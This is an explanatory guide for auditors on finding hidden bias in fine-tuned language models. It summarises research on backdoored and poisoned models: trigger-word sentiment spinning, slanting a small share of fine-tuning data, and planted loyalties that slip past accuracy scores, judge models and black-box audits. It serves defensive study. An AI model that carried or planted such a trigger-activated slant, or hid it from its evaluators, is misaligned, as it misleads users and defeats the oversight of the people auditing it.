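# Detecting hidden bias in fine-tuned text generators

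## What a hidden slant is and how a model comes to have one

Hidden bias in a text generator is a consistent tendency to write more favourably or more harshly about particular people, companies or countries than the input supports, in ways that ordinary readers and quality tests miss. A text generator is a program that takes in text and writes new text in response, such as a summary of an article, a translation or an answer to a customer's question. Most text generators today are large language models. Such a model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to determine how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. The program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same input can therefore produce different outputs on different runs, and for most inputs many outputs would be acceptable.

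### How developers train a text generator

Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's weights until the model predicts the next word well. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which adapts the model to a task or a manner of answering. A publisher that wants a summariser, for example, might fine-tune a model on several thousand articles paired with good summaries. The large laboratories also fine-tune their own models after pretraining, in a series of steps called post-training. It usually starts with example answers for the model to imitate. In a later step, preference optimisation, the algorithm takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one. In an audit, the base model is the model before the fine-tuning being audited, so it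 may be a raw pretrained model or somebody else's finished chatbot.

Few organisations do all of this themselves. Pretraining costs more than most can afford, so they download a model that someone else has released. Writing good training examples takes skilled labour, so they download those too, pay an outside firm to write them, or have another language model write and grade them. Somebody else's preferences can enter the product at each of these steps, and the final organisation often receives little more than a file of weights and a table of test scores.

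### What counts as a slant

A model has a slant when its outputs systematically favour or disfavour a named entity beyond what the input supports. A named entity is any person, organisation, product, place or country that the text refers to by name.

Slant differs from factual error. If a summariser reports a revenue of 30 million as 3 million, anyone with the source article can catch the error. A slanted summary may contain no false statements, because the slant lies in what the model puts first, what it leaves out and which adjectives it picks. Factual errors matter to an audit mainly when they consistently favour the same side.

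Not every difference in treatment is a slant. A company with a fraud conviction may fairly get worse press than its competitors, and a summariser that reports the conviction is working properly. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) avoids this problem by using sentences whose content determines the correct answer and changing only the name. One sentence describes a country whose funding claims collapsed once its partners asked for verification. The correct label is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria, so any change in the model's judgement when the name is swapped is due to the name.

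A slant is harder to identify in answers to open questions. If a user asks whether a certain firm is a good employer, the input contains no evidence either way, and a harsh answer may reflect the firm's actual record. An auditor can show that the model treats two firms differently, but needs outside facts before calling the difference a slant.

### Why a slant can stay hidden

This kind of slant appears only when the input contains a particular name, topic or condition, called the trigger. A developer can run any number of tests without the trigger and never see the slant.

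The trigger is often a name, but it can be something as general as the language of the question. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave language models short accounts of disputes between two countries and asked which country's conduct was more justified. They scored the answers in log-odds, where zero is neutral and +1 means odds of roughly 2.7 to 1 in a country's favour. The chat model from the French company Mistral scored −1.46 on France when the text was in English and +0.45 when it was in French. The English figure is uncertain because the model put only about 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers. Still, an English-only test would have missed the pro-French result.

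Even when the trigger is present, each output can look reasonable. Suppose a shop uses a model to summarise customer reviews, and one review describes a cordless vacuum cleaner that cleans well and runs quietly, with a 25-minute battery and a dust bin that is awkward to empty. An auditor has the model summarise the review twice, changing only the brand.

> "The Velmar cleans thoroughly and runs quietly. Owners should plan around a 25-minute battery and a bin that takes some getting used to."

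> "The Ostrel manages only 25 minutes on a charge and its bin is awkward to empty, though it does clean thoroughly and quietly."

Both summaries are accurate, fluent and cover the same four points, so a shopper who saw either one would have no complaint. This pair doesn't prove a slant, because a program that samples its words might have written the two the other way round on the next run. But suppose the auditor puts 200 reviews through the summariser under each name, and the summary opens with the drawbacks in 12 of the Velmar cases and 95 of the Ostrel cases. Those counts would show a slant that an editor who checks ten summaries a day would almost certainly miss.

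### Where slants come from

A planted slant is one that somebody deliberately put into the model through its training or training data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, trained summarisers whose summaries turned positive when the text mentioned a chosen name. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, got a similar effect by slanting a small share of the fine-tuning examples. The person responsible may be a data supplier or a developer, acting by choice or under orders. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes between the biases that models absorb from society's texts and human feedback, and the restrictions that Chinese companies impose because regulation compels them to. If such a restriction slants the outputs, the slant counts as planted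 even though the regulation is public, because a planted slant has to be intentional but doesn't have to be secret.

An inherited slant is one that nobody intended. It can come from pretraining text or from ordinary post-training.

State media are a well-documented example of the pretraining route. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million articles by state-run or state-funded outlets from FineWeb, a large open collection of web text for pretraining. These outlets supply well under 1% of pages in English, but their share is far larger in languages with little web text, such as Belarusian (7.8%) and Uyghur (17.8%).

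In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether state media in the training data influences a model. They continued the pretraining of an open model, Llama 2 13B, on news that the Chinese government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect in the same direction, so some of the effect comes from Chinese-language writing in general. The evidence for a current commercial model is only correlational. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* shows that, across 38 countries, the less free a country's press is, the more GPT-5.5's answers in that country's language favour those in power, compared with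 its answers in English.

Waight and colleagues liken this mechanism to data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, except that it does not require intent. The comparison is fair, but it makes the classification awkward, because the text alone may not show whether a slant was planted. A government that began writing for web crawlers as well as for citizens would be planting a slant, but its text could look exactly like what it publishes now.

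Post-training can produce a slant even when the data barely mention the entities concerned. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories and, separately, to recommend one and then pick. The most common answer changed in 26 categories, from Nike to Brooks, for example, and from Chrome to Firefox. Parikh traced the change in three open model families that come with a saved copy from each training stage. Most of it appeared during preference optimisation, which raised the new favourite's share by 11 to 24 percentage points. Yet when Parikh searched 260,000 preference pairs from one of those families for requests for advice in these categories, the better answer named the new favourite only 3 times. Parikh suspects that the language models that graded the answers passed on a general taste. This is plausible, but the evidence is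 thin. In the one family where it could be tested, the pick moved 8 points towards the grader's own brand (90% interval 2 to 14).

Bladon and Bent also trace the change to post-training. They compared seven pretrained models with the finished chat models built on them, and in six cases post-training moved the model in the direction associated with the developer's country or region. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because seven coin flips would split at least that unevenly about one time in eight, and all the models were small. But the result for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 is hard to dismiss on its own. Its score on China went from −0.15, statistically indistinguishable from neutral, to +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1.

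A slant that first appears during post-training can still owe a good deal to pretraining. Bladon and Bent concede that a pretrained model may have preferences that their multiple-choice questions do not reveal. Parikh found that when a sentence is worded as advice, pretrained models already lean towards the option they favour after post-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) showed that reward models, which score answers during post-training, carry over values from the pretrained models they are built on, even when developers train them on identical preference data. Most likely, pretraining supplies the associations and post-training determines which of them appear in the model's output.

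### Why the origin matters to an auditor

The right response to a slant depends on where it came from. If somebody planted it, the buyer needs to know who, and has reason to distrust everything else from the same supplier. If it came from pretraining text, it is probably in the base model too, and repeating the fine-tuning with cleaner examples may not remove it. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied a related but milder tendency, the habit of giving one fixed answer where many would do. Habits that persisted when the question was reworded mostly came from pretraining. Further training cut their frequency by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for habits tied to one wording.

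Changing the training data may reduce a slant that came from ordinary fine-tuning, but the effect depends on which examples are changed. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) describes a model, fine-tuned on 700,000 advertising examples, that ranked one retailer above all but one of its rivals when only the advertiser's name changed. Removing half of that retailer's examples at random made no meaningful difference. Removing half of its favourably labelled examples reduced the preference, which suggests that the model had learned the preference from the balance of labels and that the number of examples mattered little.

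A model's outputs alone are seldom enough to establish where its slant came from. In Parikh's survey, Anthropic's models recommended Anthropic's own assistant in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other laboratories' models, but we can't tell from these figures whether anyone intended that result. Bladon and Bent say they cannot distinguish a deliberate aim from a side effect of training for helpfulness or harmlessness. The size of a slant is at best a hint of its origin. According to *From Data to Behavior* (2026), fine-tuning always shifts a model's preferences somewhat, but neutral data shift them much less than biased data do.

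### What an auditor can get hold of

Many auditors have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs, as any customer of an online service can. They can establish whether the outputs change with the name, by how much, and on what sort of input. They cannot tell from this why the outputs differ, and they will miss any trigger they do not think to try.

White-box access adds the weights and the internal activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it processes a text. An auditor can then read the exact probability of each word instead of estimating it from repeated runs. If the base model is also available, the auditor can check whether the slant came from fine-tuning or was already there. The auditor still can't determine the motive from this access, because the same change in the weights could be deliberate or accidental.

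The training data can show which examples taught the slant and who supplied them, and it is sometimes the best evidence available. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted favouritism in several models. Questioning the models mostly failed when the auditor did not know whom they favoured, but a check of the training data did pick out planted examples. A data set that looks clean is still weaker evidence against a slant than it seems. Parikh's search found almost no relevant examples behind a large shift, and Vo and colleagues could trace only a small fraction of their fixed answers to a particular training example.

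An auditor first chooses names and test inputs, then scores the outputs and checks whether any difference is larger than those the model shows between similar names. The auditor can then scan a longer list of candidates or, when nobody knows whom the model might favour, search for the name. If the developer will share the weights and training data, the auditor examines those next. The auditor also needs to test the audit itself on models whose slant is already known.

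## Why accuracy and fluency scores do not show a slant

Developers normally test a fine-tuned summariser or chatbot for accuracy and fluency before release, but those scores rarely reveal a slant. Some count how many words the output shares with an answer a person wrote, and others measure how well the model predicts ordinary text. A model can do well on both kinds of score while steadily favouring one company.

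### What the scores count

The standard score for summaries is ROUGE. The test set pairs each article with a summary by a human writer, known as the reference, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words the model's summary has in common with it. If the model's summary has *m* words, the reference has *r* words and the two share *k* of them, then

ROUGE-1 = 100 × 2*k* / (*m* + *r*)

Two texts made of exactly the same words score 100, and two with no word in common score 0. ROUGE-2 applies the same formula to pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L applies it to the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

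BLEU is the usual score for translations. For each length from one to four words, it calculates the share of word sequences in the model's translation that also appear in a reference translation, then averages the four shares. A penalty lowers the score of translations that are too short.

Perplexity is a measure of fluency, and it works differently. The tester gives the model a text that people wrote and records, at each position, the probability that the model assigned to the word that actually came next. For a text of *N* words,

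perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p*(next word, given the words before it) )

A perplexity of 26 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 26 equally likely words, so lower is better. The test does not use any text the model writes.

### Many valid outputs, one reference

A news article, like the vacuum-cleaner review in the previous section, has many acceptable summaries, whereas a multiplication problem has one right answer. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov relied on this difference to build their slanted models. They argue that a model can be both correct and slanted only when a task has many correct outputs, because training can then move it towards the ones that flatter someone. ROUGE and BLEU measure how far an output is from one reference, and many different outputs, slanted or not, can be equally far from it.

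One example is a BBC article about a lion that had escaped from a park in South Africa. The original model's summary scored 47.6 on ROUGE-1. The model trained to be positive wrote "A badass lion has escaped from the Karoo National Park in South Africa" and scored slightly higher, at 48.5.

The slanted summary scored higher than the original model's because of how ROUGE counts matching words. ROUGE counts each part of a hyphenated word and the *s* of a possessive as separate words, so the reference is 20 words long. The slanted summary has 13 words and shares 8 of them with the reference, so its score is 100 × 16/33, or 48.5. The original model's summary has 22 words and shares 10, which gives 100 × 20/42, or 47.6. Two of those ten matches come from a phrase that wrongly puts the park in "South Africa's north-eastern province", when the reference says Western Cape. This error raised the original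 model's score. The word "badass" lowered the slanted model's score by almost nothing, because ROUGE counts it as one unmatched word, exactly as it would count "young" or "mangy". A third model, trained to be insulting, wrote of "a lazy lion" that had escaped from "a national park". Its summary scored 56.2, partly because the second "a" matched a second "a" in the reference.

Perplexity is also insensitive to a slant because one word can become much more likely while the others become only slightly less likely. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "reliable" in sentences about a certain firm from 2% to 10%, and every other word loses probability in proportion. The model now writes "reliable" five times as often, but the test text usually has some other word at that point, and that word's probability has fallen by only about 8%. If this happens at one word in twenty, perplexity rises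 by about 0.4%, for example from 26.3 to 26.4.

### Results from deliberately slanted models

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov gave the first full demonstration of this in 2021, on three tasks. They used BART (140 million weights) to summarise BBC news, GPT-2 (124 million) to continue news articles, and two even smaller models to translate German and Russian into English. Training rewarded each model for doing its task well and, whenever the trigger appeared, for producing text that a separate classifier labelled with the chosen sentiment. In most experiments the trigger was the word "Bolshevik", which replaced a name in the article when the task was summarising.

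| Task | Score | Original model | Slanted model, no trigger | Slanted model, trigger | Outputs with the chosen sentiment, original model → slanted model with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | ROUGE-1 (higher is better) | 41.7 | 41.9 | 40.2 | 41.2% → 65.3% |
| Continuing news text | Perplexity (lower is better) | 26.3 | 26.6 | 29.4 | 48.3% → 94.4% |
| German to English | BLEU (higher is better) | 39.4 | 39.4 | 32.1 | 31.2% → 53.6% |
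| Russian to English | BLEU (higher is better) | 29.7 | 29.4 | 25.2 | 34.5% → 48.1% |

The summariser is the clearest case. On articles without the trigger, its ROUGE-1 score was slightly higher than the original model's. On articles with the trigger, ROUGE-1 fell by 1.5 points, and ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L fell by about as much, while the share of positive summaries rose by 24 percentage points.

Model size affects these scores more than a slant does. A larger version of BART had a ROUGE score of 45.1 before the slant was added and 42.9 when the slant was triggered. The smaller model scored 41.7 without a slant, so a buyer choosing between the two on ROUGE would have picked the slanted one.

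Patent summaries showed an even larger change in sentiment relative to the change in ROUGE-1. The training rewarded positive text when the trigger was present and discouraged it when the trigger was absent. On patents *without* the trigger, the share of positive summaries fell from 83.6% to 44.3%, while ROUGE-1 changed by only 0.7.

Translation is the exception, since BLEU fell noticeably, by 7.3 points when translating from German and 4.5 from Russian, or 15 to 19% of the original score. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute the drop to short texts, in which one altered word can change the meaning, and to a cruder way of inserting the trigger during training. The first explanation fits the general argument, because a sentence has fewer good translations than an article has good summaries. The second means that a more careful attacker might have reduced the score less.

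The sentiment figures need some caution because the classifier that counted positive outputs was also used to reward the model during training. The model may have learned to use words that the classifier scores as positive, as much as to express a favourable attitude. The GPT-2 samples suggest that it did. One four-sentence passage about the lion, which an editor would reject at a glance, uses "fantastic" three times, once in praise of "protection measures" after a killing. Perplexity on text with the trigger rose by 12%, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe as slight. A developer could easily attribute that rise to an unfamiliar word in the input.

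### When a language model grades the answers

ROUGE needs a reference answer, which open questions often lack. Developers now commonly use a judge model instead, a language model that scores another model's outputs. A judge model reads the whole answer, so one might expect it to notice a slant better than ROUGE does.

Yan and colleagues tested this in 2023 on Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama model on 52,000 examples. They replaced 1% of those examples with slanted ones about a single topic, then gave the resulting model three types of instructions. The general set had 218 instructions covering 29 skills. The trigger set had 200 open-ended instructions about the slanted topic, none close in wording to the training examples. The contrast sets had 200 instructions of the same kind for each of nine related topics. GPT-4 rated the quality of the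 answers from 1 to 10, and ChatGPT separately rated their sentiment towards the topic.

| Topic and direction of the slant | Quality, general questions | Quality, questions on the topic | Answers with the planted sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, hostile | 5.1 → 5.0 | 7.3 → 5.3 | 0% → 44.5% |
| OpenAI, hostile | 5.1 → 5.0 | 7.0 → 4.4 | 6% → 72% |
| Abortion, hostile | 5.1 → 5.2 | 7.4 → 6.4 | 10% → 32% |
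| Joe Biden, favourable | 5.1 → 5.1 | 7.3 → 6.6 | 82.5% → 93% |
| OpenAI, favourable | 5.1 → 5.1 | 7.0 → 6.0 | 82% → 97% |
| Abortion, favourable | 5.1 → 5.2 | 7.4 → 6.7 | 35.5% → 73% |

The slanted models were indistinguishable from the original on general questions. Questions on related topics would not have revealed the slant either. The model hostile to Biden gave negative answers about Kamala Harris 1.5% of the time, up from zero, and about Donald Trump 36% of the time, up from 35.5%.

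On questions about the topic itself, quality ratings did fall, and by a good deal in the hostile cases, evidently because the judge marked down the hostile content. A model that Yan and colleagues trained on neutral answers to the same Biden questions still scored 7.1, so the extra training did not cause the drop. When they asked the older OpenAI model, which had written the training answers, to be subtly negative about Biden, its rating fell by 2.1 points, nearly the same as the slanted model's 2.0-point drop.

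The rater did not reliably mark down slanted answers. Its instructions list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but not balance. In one example, three versions of the model summarise Biden's position on gun violence. The original model's answer scored 8, and the favourable and hostile answers each scored 7. The hostile answer lists much the same policies, then adds that many critics think he has not done enough. Yan and colleagues read the slanted answers themselves and found the bias hard to identify without looking things up.

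On all three topics, quality fell less when the model was trained to praise the subject (0.7 to 1.0 points) than when it was trained to be hostile (1.0 to 2.6). For Biden and OpenAI, this gap is poor evidence that judge models are more tolerant of flattery, because the original model already gave favourable answers about both more than 80% of the time and praise training had little left to change. Relative to the number of answers that changed, praise lowered quality more than hostility did. Abortion is a better test because the original model had room to move in both directions. On that topic, the favourable training changed more answers (37.5 percentage points against 22) and lowered quality less (0.7 against 1.0). This is one topic and one judge, but it suggests that a planted preference for something may be harder to catch through quality ratings than a planted dislike.

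### How an average hides the loss

Even where a slant does lower a score, developers usually report the average over a whole test set, and few of the inputs in it will mention the name. Suppose that a test set has 10,000 articles, that 50 of them mention the favoured company, and that the slant costs 1.5 points of ROUGE-1 on those 50, as it did for the BART summariser. The average falls by

(50 / 10,000) × 1.5 = 0.0075 points

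A score reported to one decimal place would almost certainly look the same. On articles without the trigger, the slanted summariser's score differed from the original's by 0.2, about 27 times as much, because of the extra round of training. A far cruder fault would also be hard to see. If the model wrote gibberish for all 50 articles and scored zero on each, an average of 41.7 would fall by 0.21.

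Fifty in 10,000 is also too high an estimate for most names. Yan and colleagues found that only 7 of the 52,000 examples in Alpaca's original training data mention Joe Biden, who was president at the time. At that rate, a test set of 10,000 would contain one or two questions about him. Their general set of 218 would have to be about 34 times as large to contain one on average. A regional bank or a candidate for mayor would come up even less often.

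### Scoring only the inputs that contain the name

A developer can avoid dilution by computing the same score on only the test inputs that mention a given name. In the experiments above, this would have revealed a loss of 1.5 points of ROUGE-1, 7.3 points of BLEU or 2 points of rated quality that was invisible in the overall score. It takes almost no extra work when the scores for individual inputs already exist, and it is a good first check for anyone who has a particular name in mind.

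A quality score means little without a baseline. After the hostile training, Alpaca's answers about Biden scored 5.3 for quality, which is higher than its 5.0 on general questions. The drop is visible only when compared with the original model's 7.3 on the same Biden questions. A developer who did the fine-tuning can run the base model on the same inputs, but a customer who bought the finished product often can't and has to compare scores for different names instead, even though some names appear in harder articles than others.

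The check also needs enough articles that contain the name. Suppose the difference between two models' ROUGE-1 scores varies from article to article with a standard deviation of 12 points. With 50 articles, the standard error of the average difference is 1.7 points, which is larger than the 1.5-point drop. It takes about 250 articles for the drop to reach two standard errors. If the test set has too few, the tester can insert the name into articles about other people, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did. An out-of-place name may itself lower the score, so the original model has to summarise the altered articles too.

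Accuracy scores can also favor a slanted model when the test references come from the same supplier as the training data. Developers often set aside part of a purchased data set for testing. If the supplier wrote flattering summaries of one company throughout, the references will flatter it too, and a model that has learned the slant will match them better than an unbiased model would.

The size of a drop in score also does not indicate the size of the slant, because the two rise together for a single model and data set but not across data sets. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov repeated the BBC experiment with other triggers, including Twitter, the United Nations and invented people such as "Marsha Mellow". Triggers that raised the share of positive summaries by 27 to 30 percentage points lowered ROUGE-1 by 2.0 to 2.4 points, and triggers that raised it by 8 to 11 percentage points lowered ROUGE-1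 by 0.7 to 0.9. On a collection of articles from 38 news publishers, however, ROUGE-1 fell by 3.7 points with the trigger, while the share of positive summaries rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

A slant can also leave the score on articles with the trigger unchanged. One version of the BBC summariser scored 41.7 on these articles, the same as the original model. It wrote positive summaries for 43.1% of them, hardly more than the original's 41.2%, so on that measure the slant had failed. But for articles without the trigger, the share of positive summaries had fallen to 21.7%. The model was now about twice as likely to write a positive summary when the trigger name appeared, because it had become harsher about everyone else. The scores barely reflected this change, with only a 0.6 drop on articles without the trigger.

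A drop in score for one name is a good reason to look further, but the absence of a drop is only weak evidence that the model is unbiased. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's detection test works from a list of candidate names and does not use ROUGE. Yan and colleagues found quality ratings more useful for filtering the training examples.

### Whether newer benchmarks do better

Both sets of experiments are dated. BART and GPT-2 are tiny by current standards, Alpaca is a weak chatbot, and the judge was a GPT-4 version from June 2023. Developers today mostly report scores on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence on whether those scores would reveal a planted preference. It added ten planted examples to 1,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion weights. The examples taught a model to work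 a chosen item, such as a country or a year, into one kind of writing, such as poems. Eleven of the models did so more than 70% of the time, each in its most vulnerable configuration.

Sun and colleagues then ran the original and altered models on three standard benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), HellaSwag (choosing the most likely ending for a short passage), and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). Scores changed by 1.0 percentage point on average, and the altered model did better in nearly half of the 36 comparisons. The largest change was a gain of 3.4 points.

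This evidence is indirect, because the models in that comparison had learned to mention a particular year rather than to favour anyone. But the explanation should also apply to slanted models. All three benchmarks are multiple-choice tests in which each question has one correct option, so the model never chooses among valid answers. Adding more such benchmarks would measure the model's knowledge better, but would not show how it writes when it has a choice.

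A planted item seems to appear more often when the task allows more freedom. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the freedom allowed by four writing tasks from 1 to 10. Writing a poem from a title scored 7.0, and the planted item appeared in 39% of the poems on average. The other three tasks scored 3.0 to 3.9, and the item appeared in 12 to 22% of their outputs. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the argument about multiple valid outputs.

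Tests that run the code a model writes and check the results can miss a slant too. Yan and colleagues also trained a version of Alpaca to insert a useless line into Python programs. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the line appeared in 39.6% of the model's answers. The line doesn't change a program's result, so it didn't count against the model, whose share of problems solved rose from 9.8% to 12.8%.

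Better models may make a slant harder to detect. Lamerton and Roger trained models to favour a politician under a narrow set of conditions and otherwise act as ordinary assistants, so a general benchmark would show very little of the slant.

Comparing two of a model's own outputs can reveal a slant. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) proposes two scores for political bias based on such comparisons. The model argues both for and against each of two subjects that play similar parts on opposite sides, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. One score measures whether the tone and framing are consistent across the pair, and the other whether the model is equally helpful to both sides. A model that wrote an eloquent case for Obama and a grudging one for Reagan would do badly on the first score, even if both essays were accurate and fluent.

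## Choosing the names and writing the test inputs

The substitution test is the basic tool for finding a slant. An auditor runs the same input through the model several times, changing only the name, and compares the outputs. If a difference persists over many inputs, the name caused it.

It is hard to change a name without changing anything else. *Bias Beyond English* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a sentence about an irritating conversation with a boy. Replacing "boy" with "girl" changes only the gender, but "woman" would also change the age, "lady" the tone, and "sister" the relationship to the speaker. A company's or politician's name carries a nationality, a line of work and a reputation, so most of the effort goes into choosing names and inputs that keep those differences small.

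### Listing the names worth testing

An auditor can begin by asking who would gain from a slant. If a regional newspaper buys a summariser, those with something to gain include the supplier, its owners and investors, whoever sold it the training data, the government of the country where it operates, and politicians seeking office in the region. Their rivals could gain too, because a summariser that is harsh about one bank helps competing banks.

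The auditor then adds the names that will appear most often in the model's inputs. The newspaper could count the names in last year's articles, while published audits rely on public sources. Elbouanani and colleagues chose politicians by how often articles in a large news collection mentioned them. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, chose controversial people by how often editors changed their Wikipedia pages. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue. These methods all favour famous names and would miss a candidate for mayor, so the auditor should first ask who would gain from a bias.

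A language model can also draw up the list. Elbouanani and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to list 20 companies for each combination of ten industries and six world regions, then checked 200 of the 1,200 by hand and found no errors. This method is fast and covers industries and regions evenly, but the companies will probably be mostly well-known ones, so an auditor who cares about small firms should add some from a business register.

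Each entry needs every form of the name. Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, matched forms one by one, so that "Donald J. Trump" became "Joe R. Biden" and "D. Trump" became "J. Biden". But "Trumpian" and "realdonaldtrump" were still among the words that distinguished the original summaries from the swapped ones. For a company, the forms include abbreviations, brands and perhaps the chief executive's name, since a brand name may trigger a slant that the parent company's name does not.

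### Choosing comparison names

Comparison names show how the model treats similar names in general, and one is rarely enough. Zhou and Tan gave four summarisers news articles about Donald Trump and replaced his name with Joe Biden's, Barack Obama's or George W. Bush's. The three summarisers that write their own sentences, rather than copying whole ones from the article, mentioned Trump less often than any of his replacements. If Biden had been the only comparison, the result could equally have meant that the models mentioned Biden unusually often.

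The names should match in type of entity, industry, country and gender. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that a program for detecting abusive comments rated the same text as more abusive when it contained the names of politicians and actors than when it contained the names of musicians and athletes. If a test compares a senator with a footballer, a bias against all senators could look like a bias against that particular senator.

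For less famous people, the sound of the name also matters. Elbouanani and colleagues measured how similarly the models responded to each pair of politicians across all their test sentences. The most similar pairs mostly shared a first name, such as Piotr Zgorzelski and Piotr Grzymowicz, whatever their politics. When a model has learned little about a person, it apparently relies on what it has learned about the name. The same group's earlier study, *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025), placed 1,319 politicians' names in 450 political sentences. Names of Russian or Hungarian origin scored lower than Western names even after an adjustment for politics. A little-known Hungarian mayor therefore needs to be compared with other little-known Hungarians.

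Fame also matters because a model has more associations, good and bad, with a famous name. An auditor can roughly match names for fame by counting mentions in a news archive. Matching a bank's record takes more judgement. If the bank under test has paid a large fine for money laundering, at least some of the comparison banks should have too. No comparison name will match on everything, so several that are imperfect in different ways are better than one.

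A comparison name can also be too closely related to the target name. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested a summariser with a slant planted on Twitter, Facebook also showed some of the slant. Comparing Twitter only with Facebook would therefore have hidden part of it.

Invented names are useful as a reference because they have no record, but they should supplement real names, not replace them. The 2025 study replaced politicians' names with fictional but plausible ones and found that this partly corrected the models' unreliability in judging sentiment. However, a model may write more cautiously about any company that was not in its training data. If a real bank gets warmer summaries than an invented one, the cause may be the model's familiarity with the real bank.

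### Putting a name into existing text

The crudest way to make a test input is to replace a random word in a document with the name. This works on any text and takes seconds, but the result is usually ungrammatical. With the company name "Ostrel", for example, "The council approved the new bridge" might become "The council Ostrel the new bridge". Because the name plays no part in the story, a summariser is likely to leave it out, and the summary may then not reveal any bias in how the model portrays the company.

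Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's alternative, smart replacement, finds a name that appears in both the article and its reference summary and replaces it throughout. This keeps the text grammatical and gives the new name to someone who matters in the story. They also found that a planted slant worked better with the name in some positions than in others, so test inputs should not always have the name in the opening sentence.

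Software can do this replacement on a large scale. *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (2024) used a program that recognises personal names to find them in real tweets, then substituted common names from a chosen country while keeping the gender the same. The advantage of real documents is that they resemble what the model will process in use, with all their digressions and mixed evidence. The drawback is that they are about somebody in particular. Suppose an auditor takes an article about Tesla and changes the company to Toyota:

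> "Toyota is recalling the Model 3, the electric saloon that it builds in Fremont, California."

The sentence is false, and a model that has learned about the car industry may correct it, hedge or leave the company out. The summary will then differ from the Tesla summary because the text contradicts what the model has learned, even if the model has no bias between the two companies.

Zhou and Tan avoided the worst cases by using only articles that mentioned Trump or Biden but not both. Otherwise, replacing Trump's name in a report of a debate between them would have Biden debating himself. They didn't adjust titles, and they note that a swap between a man and a woman would also require changing the pronouns. The summaries changed most when the article was mainly about the politician, and "impeachment" was one of the words most typical of the Trump articles in this group. They changed least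 when the article was about the police or COVID-19. Zhou and Tan attribute this difference to how central the politician was to the story. They are probably right, but some swaps also created false events, such as Biden's impeachment in 2020, which may have changed the summaries too. The experiment cannot separate the two effects.

A story's setting causes a less obvious version of the same problem, because a Japanese name may seem unusual in a story set in rural Ohio. *What is in a name?* (2025) studied how names affect embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent a text's meaning. It repeated its test on book plots that mention no country, city or town, and changing the characters' names still altered the embeddings substantially.

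A better solution is to compare the replacement names only with each other. If the auditor takes an article about Tesla and inserts Toyota, Honda and Nissan in turn, the text is equally false for all three, so a difference between them is much easier to interpret. Prabhakaran and colleagues avoided comparisons with an original name by replacing pronouns. They took 1,000 short online comments from each of four sources, all containing a pronoun such as "he" or "she", and replaced it with a famous name. If they had searched for comments that already contained particular names, their sample would have been skewed by what people usually write about those celebrities.

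When only the name changed, the abuse score, which runs from 0 to 1, differed by more than 0.1 on average between the lowest- and highest-scoring names. In a simple example, "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" scored 0.69. The effect was larger in comments with few signs of abuse, where the rest of the wording had less influence on the score. An auditor should therefore include documents with mild or mixed evidence, because a glowing review or a damning verdict may outweigh the name's effect.

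Name swaps don't work in sentences where the judgement depends entirely on the name. Prabhakaran and colleagues give the example of "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi", which a model should treat differently. An auditor has to remove such sentences, and the only reliable way to find them is to read a sample of the inputs with each name in place.

### Templates

A template is a sentence or short text with a blank for the name. The auditor writes the rest, so the text can avoid details that fit only one company or country. The same template works for a thousand names, and the auditor can decide the correct answer in advance.

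Grammar is a minor problem in English templates but a larger one in other languages. For their German templates, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had to make articles and noun endings agree with the inserted word. In Spanish, some emotions take the verb "to be" and others take "to have". In Russian, many names change their endings according to their role in the sentence. A template that ignores this will produce errors for only some names, which breaks the rule that only the name may change.

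Small changes to a template's wording, such as replacing "failed" with "reportedly failed", can also shift a model's answers, so a result from five templates may reflect their wording more than any bias in the model. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise testing several paraphrases of each template.

### A large audit with templates

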